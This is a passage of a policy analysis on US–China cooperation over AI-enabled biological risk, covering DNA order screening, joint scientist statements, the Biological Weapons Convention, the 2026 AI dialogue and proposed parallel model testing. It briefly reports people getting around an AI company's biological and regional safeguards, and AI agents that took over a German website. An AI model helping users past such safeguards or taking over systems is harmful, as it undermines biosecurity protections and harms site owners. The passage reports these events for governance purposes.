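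Current machines are limited, so screening commercial orders is still worthwhile. But the objection will become stronger as the machines improve, and it is easier to build controls into a machine before a laboratory buys it. A shared minimum that covered only mail-order DNA would soon be out of date. Monrad and colleagues accept that AI and other technical advances could eventually make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would change their priorities if that happened.

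A fully public list of sequences and screening rules would show attackers what suppliers look for, but a foreign government has little reason to trust a list it can't inspect. A public core list with confidential national additions would be a workable compromise. Countries could then judge each other's systems by their results in agreed tests, without seeing every rule.

The American list of approved suppliers raises the same conflict. Laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but it makes Sentinel Bio's strategic ambiguity harder to maintain, even though an unlisted supplier may screen carefully. The conflict would largely disappear if every supplier had to qualify before selling to anyone.

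Mistrust between the two governments may be the hardest obstacle. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor for the drug industry, to a list of "Chinese military companies", and removed it only after a court order. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains that a separate list of "biotechnology companies of concern" is due by 18 December. A Chinese company could reasonably fear that information it gave American inspectors would later count against it.

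ChinaTalk argues that screening does not require the trust that arms control does, because a country that screens orders becomes safer whatever its rival does, while one that gives up weapons becomes weaker if its rival cheats. Each government could therefore begin with its own suppliers and publish evidence of progress. Both countries would gain from acting alone, but each would remain exposed to the other's weakest supplier, because a pandemic that began with an unscreened order in one would reach the other.

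Screening would also do little to stop a government from making biological weapons in its own laboratories, since that government could exempt those laboratories from its rules. A shared minimum would mainly protect against individuals and small groups. That makes it less ambitious than arms control but easier to agree on, because neither government has to reveal anything about its military to check what a commercial supplier sells.

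## Talks between governments and between scientists on AI and biological risk

Chinese and US scientists have discussed biological risk for years, and the two governments announced a formal AI dialogue in September 2026. Each country can make its own suppliers screen DNA orders without consulting anyone else, but if the two governments want to warn each other about a dangerous AI model, they need to agree on what counts as dangerous and whom to call.

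### What scientists have agreed

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of July 2021 are mainly about laboratories. Tianjin University's biosafety centre wrote them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. They are ten principles that universities and research institutes can use to write codes of conduct. Under these principles, for example, scientists should consider possible misuse before starting a project and weigh the benefits against the harms when they publish.

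The Guidelines came out more than a year before ChatGPT and do not cover the release of AI models. Their principle on publishing is still directly relevant to the Shanghai team's July 2026 preprint, which critics said revealed too much. China and Pakistan asked the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the Guidelines, but the treaty's 2022 review conference ended without an endorsement, and they remain voluntary.

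In July 2025, 43 people signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. They warn that AI could help more people cause biological harm and could make the worst attacks worse, possibly within the next few years. They ask governments, companies and scientists to develop "governance mechanisms" and "technical guardrails", terms so vague that almost anyone could agree to them. Four of the signatories work at Chinese organisations: the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. All 43 signed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers or governments.

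A more specific text comes from Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between people outside government. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has ties to the foreign ministry, make seven requests in their *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. They call for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. They also want joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI, and jointly developed standards for overseeing dual-use research. They agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

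CACDA's secretary-general signed for the association, which gives the text more institutional weight in China than four scientists' personal signatures would. The request for mandatory screening matters most, because a Chinese official who wanted a national rule could cite a Chinese arms control body's existing support for it.

Scientists went further on AI at the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in London on 17–19 April 2026. The series produced the red lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. Yao founded it with Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement, which the participants drafted and signed together. In it, they ask states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and say that the United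 States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

For biology, the London signatories want each leading AI country to be able to measure whether a model helps experts and non-experts cause harm. They would give authorities early access to the most worrying models, under a tiered system like laboratory biosafety levels. They also want companies to strengthen their safeguards, countries to coordinate on mandatory DNA screening, and governments to pay for better defences against outbreaks.

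The signatories' advice on open-weight models is less consistent. They say that only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until broader defences mature. Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model in this way, so this seems to rule out releasing the weights of any model with such capabilities. But for open-weight models, the signatories ask developers only to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which they admit is not a lasting solution on its own. They could have asked for legally binding thresholds in biology that would trigger testing and delay a release, as they do in the section on cyberattacks.

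They also make the evidence sound stronger in some places than in others. They say that AI is putting lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts, but later limit this to help with "some steps of laboratory work" as of mid-2025. The later claim is much closer to what Hong and colleagues found in their wet-lab trial.

It is hard to credit any government action to these statements. The American screening policy of November 2026 does part of what the scientists asked for, but it stems from an executive order of May 2025, which predates the NTI statement. China has not announced a national screening rule. The statements may still have helped by showing officials which requests scientists in both countries would support. Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in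 which Edelman has taken part for seven years, and describes biological risk as a shared concern.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main treaty on the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The United States and China are both members. Its ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already applies to pathogens designed with AI. Each member must also prevent anyone on its territory, including terrorists, from making biological weapons.

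The Biological Weapons Convention is weak on enforcement because it has no verification body, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an organisation with inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members exchange annual reports about their laboratories, and a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto. In 2022 the members set up a working group to discuss verification, among other things.

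*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* argues that the treaty relies on the outdated assumption that biological weapons will come mostly from states with complex supply chains. Goldsmith, who wrote the paper and specialises in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, recommends that the United States monitor online forums for signs that people are building harmful biological models, and that it not rule out sharing intelligence with China. Sharing could work for threats from small groups, which both governments want to prevent, but an American agency would be reluctant to share a warning that revealed how it got the information.

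Inspectors would help detect secret state weapons programmes, but they would do much less about the misuse of AI. A laboratory that makes a weapon may leave traces, while model weights look the same on an attacker's computer as on a vaccine company's.

### China and the network of AI institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of government bodies that test AI models. China was not a founder and is not known to have joined since. The British and American institutes have jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, but no Chinese evaluators took part.

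Chinese researchers meet members of the network elsewhere. Singapore, one of the network's founders, organised a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. The resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei alongside a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Such meetings are useful for comparing methods but less suitable for sharing confidential test results, which a researcher at Fudan or Huawei would probably need official permission to disclose.

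The China AI Safety and Development Association would be the obvious body to join the network or work alongside it. But the association is made up of Chinese institutions, and a foreign government would want to know which of them would see any sensitive results it shared.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round. Early plans for the September meeting focused on hacking. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the main American concerns as AI-directed cyberattacks and distillation (training a model on another model's output).

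The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, negotiated with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for 12 hours in New York on 20 September. The next day Bessent announced a dialogue, a line for reporting incidents, and another meeting two months later in Shenzhen. He said the two sides would next define shared protocols for critical threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The scientists in London had asked for something similar in April, though there is no evidence that their statement influenced this plan.

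Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The new name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He did not mention biology in the reported remarks, though a discussion of testing could easily include it.

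Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

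The November exchange therefore took place between the leaders, but it is unclear whether the new dialogue held a separate session. These accounts of the summit do not mention biology, though officials may have discussed it in private. The September promise of shared protocols on biological weapons has not led to a published text, a publicly named group of experts or an announced deadline.

### Three ways to cooperate

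If the dialogue takes up biology, the two governments could start with measures that reveal little about either country's laboratories, such as the three in the table.

| Measure | Who does what | What stays secret | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of a dangerous biological capability | Experts from both countries draft it, and each government adopts it | Particular pathogens and the steps that attackers find hardest | The two sides rate the same public model very differently |
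| Parallel tests | Each country's evaluators use their own questions, then exchange scores and methods | The questions, the models' answers and ways around safeguards | The other side tests the same public model and gets a very different result |
| Notice of incidents and open-weight releases | Developers tell their own government, which tells the other | Users' names, hazardous methods and weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Anyone can see an unannounced release, but a hidden incident may come out only through a leak or the press |

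Existing thresholds are hard to compare because Anthropic defines its own in words, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines are benchmark scores. A shared definition of a threshold would have to specify the user, the task, the comparison and the size of the gain. For example, it could cover a model that makes biology graduates at least twice as likely to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks as similar people with only the internet. Testers would first remove the model's refusals. Governments could publish a definition like this because it would not reveal which tasks matter most to an attacker.

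This is difficult to measure. Suppose 5% of the people with only the internet finish the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group. That is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and companies are unlikely to run such a trial for every release. Easier tasks would reduce the number of people needed, and written tests could show which models need a trial, so the two countries would also have to agree on these tasks and tests.

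The working group on biological evaluations that NTI and Concordia AI set up could write a first draft of the definition, since it already includes Chinese and American organisations. Both sides could then try the definition on a few older open-weight models, which anyone can download. If they disagreed about one, they could find out why before a more important case came up.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 50 experts that the organisation held in June 2025. Several of the experts favoured releasing general test findings to the public and sharing sensitive details with a small group through protected channels. The United States and China could run parallel tests and begin by sharing only the general findings. Each side would report how many questions it asked and of what kind, whether it had removed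 the model's refusals, what tools the model had, and how the model scored.

Honest evaluators can get different results, as the refusal rates from SOSBench and SafeSci show. If American and Chinese tests differed as much as those two, nobody could tell whether a discrepancy came from dishonesty or from a different choice of questions. The two sides would first need to run both countries' tests on several public models to learn how the scores usually compare.

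Cryptographic hashes would also help. Before testing, each side could publish a hash of its question set, which is a short string of characters computed from the file that would change if even one question changed. If a dispute arose, an inspector whom both sides trusted could check the questions against the hash to confirm that the evaluators had not swapped them afterwards, though this would not show that the questions were good. A developer could also publish a hash of a model's weights, so that outsiders could check that the released file was the one it had tested.

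I think the biggest design problem with parallel tests is that the United States could check China's results more easily than China could check American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American evaluators can check Chinese results by downloading the model. The leading American models are closed, and Chinese evaluators can at most test the public version with its filters on. The Chinese government would have to rely on the US government's account of what Claude or GPT can do without filters. Evaluators in a third country could test both sides' models, but American companies would have to give them access and the Chinese government would have to trust them.

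Speed also matters, because a careful comparison that takes three years would be of little use. An expert at the FAS meeting pointed out that some of the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

**Notice of incidents and releases.** Advance notice of open-weight releases would be the easiest measure to start with. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due to be released. A standard notice period of a few weeks would give both countries' evaluators time to test biological capabilities too. The notice could include the model's name, the planned release date and a summary of the developer's tests. Either side could accept this much more easily because it would not give the other government a veto.

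The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the United States has proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about national security incidents. Such incidents are hard to define. If a developer discovered that a released model was much better at virology than it had thought, officials might not consider that an incident because nobody had yet used the ability, even though the other country would want to know about it.

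A notice from one government to another can also look like an accusation. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. If the US government passed such a case to another government, it would need to make clear that the person might be innocent, and leave out the person's name unless there was evidence of a crime.

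It would be difficult to detect a government concealing an AI incident. The Korea Times mentions agents built on OpenAI models that took over a German website in the spring, an incident Reuters revealed only in September. A government that learned of such an incident privately could keep quiet for months. A promise to report incidents is therefore worth less than a promise to announce releases, but a government caught hiding an incident would find it harder to get warnings from others.

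The incident line also has to work when relations are bad. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine notices every month might be more likely to answer such a call.

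### Obstacles on both sides

American rules already restrict some joint work. In July 2026 the White House released a policy to stop high-risk life sciences research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. American officials have applied that term to China. An American scientist might therefore be allowed to develop a virus-design model alone but not with a colleague in Shanghai. It is less clear whether the policy would cover a joint evaluation of an existing model. Exchanging scores from completed evaluations is probably safer legally, though universities may avoid even that until someone confirms it is allowed.

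American officials also accuse Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, which Beijing denies. American companies that believe the accusation will not want to give Chinese evaluators the extra access that a serious biological test requires.

China's main worry is that safety is a pretext for holding it back. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that China fears "security" could become a tool for restricting its technology. The foreign ministry has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering".

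American behaviour gives the suspicion some basis. Trump told reporters in September that he wanted to keep the American lead over China in AI, and Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit. Some American arguments for dialogue add to the suspicion. Former American officials say in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese official could read it as a reason not to take part.

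Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others have signed statements asking for real limits on AI companies, which suggests that their concern about biological risk is sincere. But Chinese officials are more likely to accept a measure that applies equally to American models and leaves chip exports out of the discussion. A rule requiring advance notice of open-weight releases would affect Chinese companies more than American ones, so the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as summaries of biological tests on closed models.

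Shared tests could also help people learn how to carry out a biological attack. A good test question shows what experts consider the hard part of a dangerous task, and a list of the questions a model answered correctly shows where it could help an attacker. The risk is greater between governments than between companies, because neither country can verify that the other has no biological weapons programme. The London signatories recognise a version of this problem and say defensive research should avoid advancing offensive abilities.

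Evaluators can reduce the risk by using harmless organisms and sharing scores for broad groups of tasks. They need to share enough detail for others to check the results, but not so much that the results become dangerous. Refusal rates are fairly safe to share, but detailed findings about where a model helped a beginner past a laboratory problem are not, and should stay with the evaluators who made them.

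### The British AI Biosecurity Lab

The United Kingdom has chosen a form of cooperation that avoids most of these problems because it does not involve a rival. On 24 October 2026 it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of government money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will also work with the lab.

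The laboratory will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work is useful whether a disease comes from an attack, an accident or nature. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which models are too dangerous to release, the hardest question in the US–China talks. The AI Security Institute, which received extra funding in the same announcement, remains responsible for testing models.

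Up to two-thirds of the headline £300 million is the companies' own products and support. This may be exactly what the researchers need, and it probably costs the companies less than the stated value. But it could make the laboratory dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among those that might create the risk. The laboratory's independence would be easier to trust if it could spend its government money on other models, including Chinese open-weight ones, when they suited the work better.

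*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" on AI. That could be valuable to Washington and Beijing, particularly if they need a third country to run parallel tests. Britain has already tested both American and Chinese models. But the biosecurity laboratory's announced company partners are all American or British, so Chinese officials would have good reason to ask for a role for their own scientists before accepting Britain as neutral.
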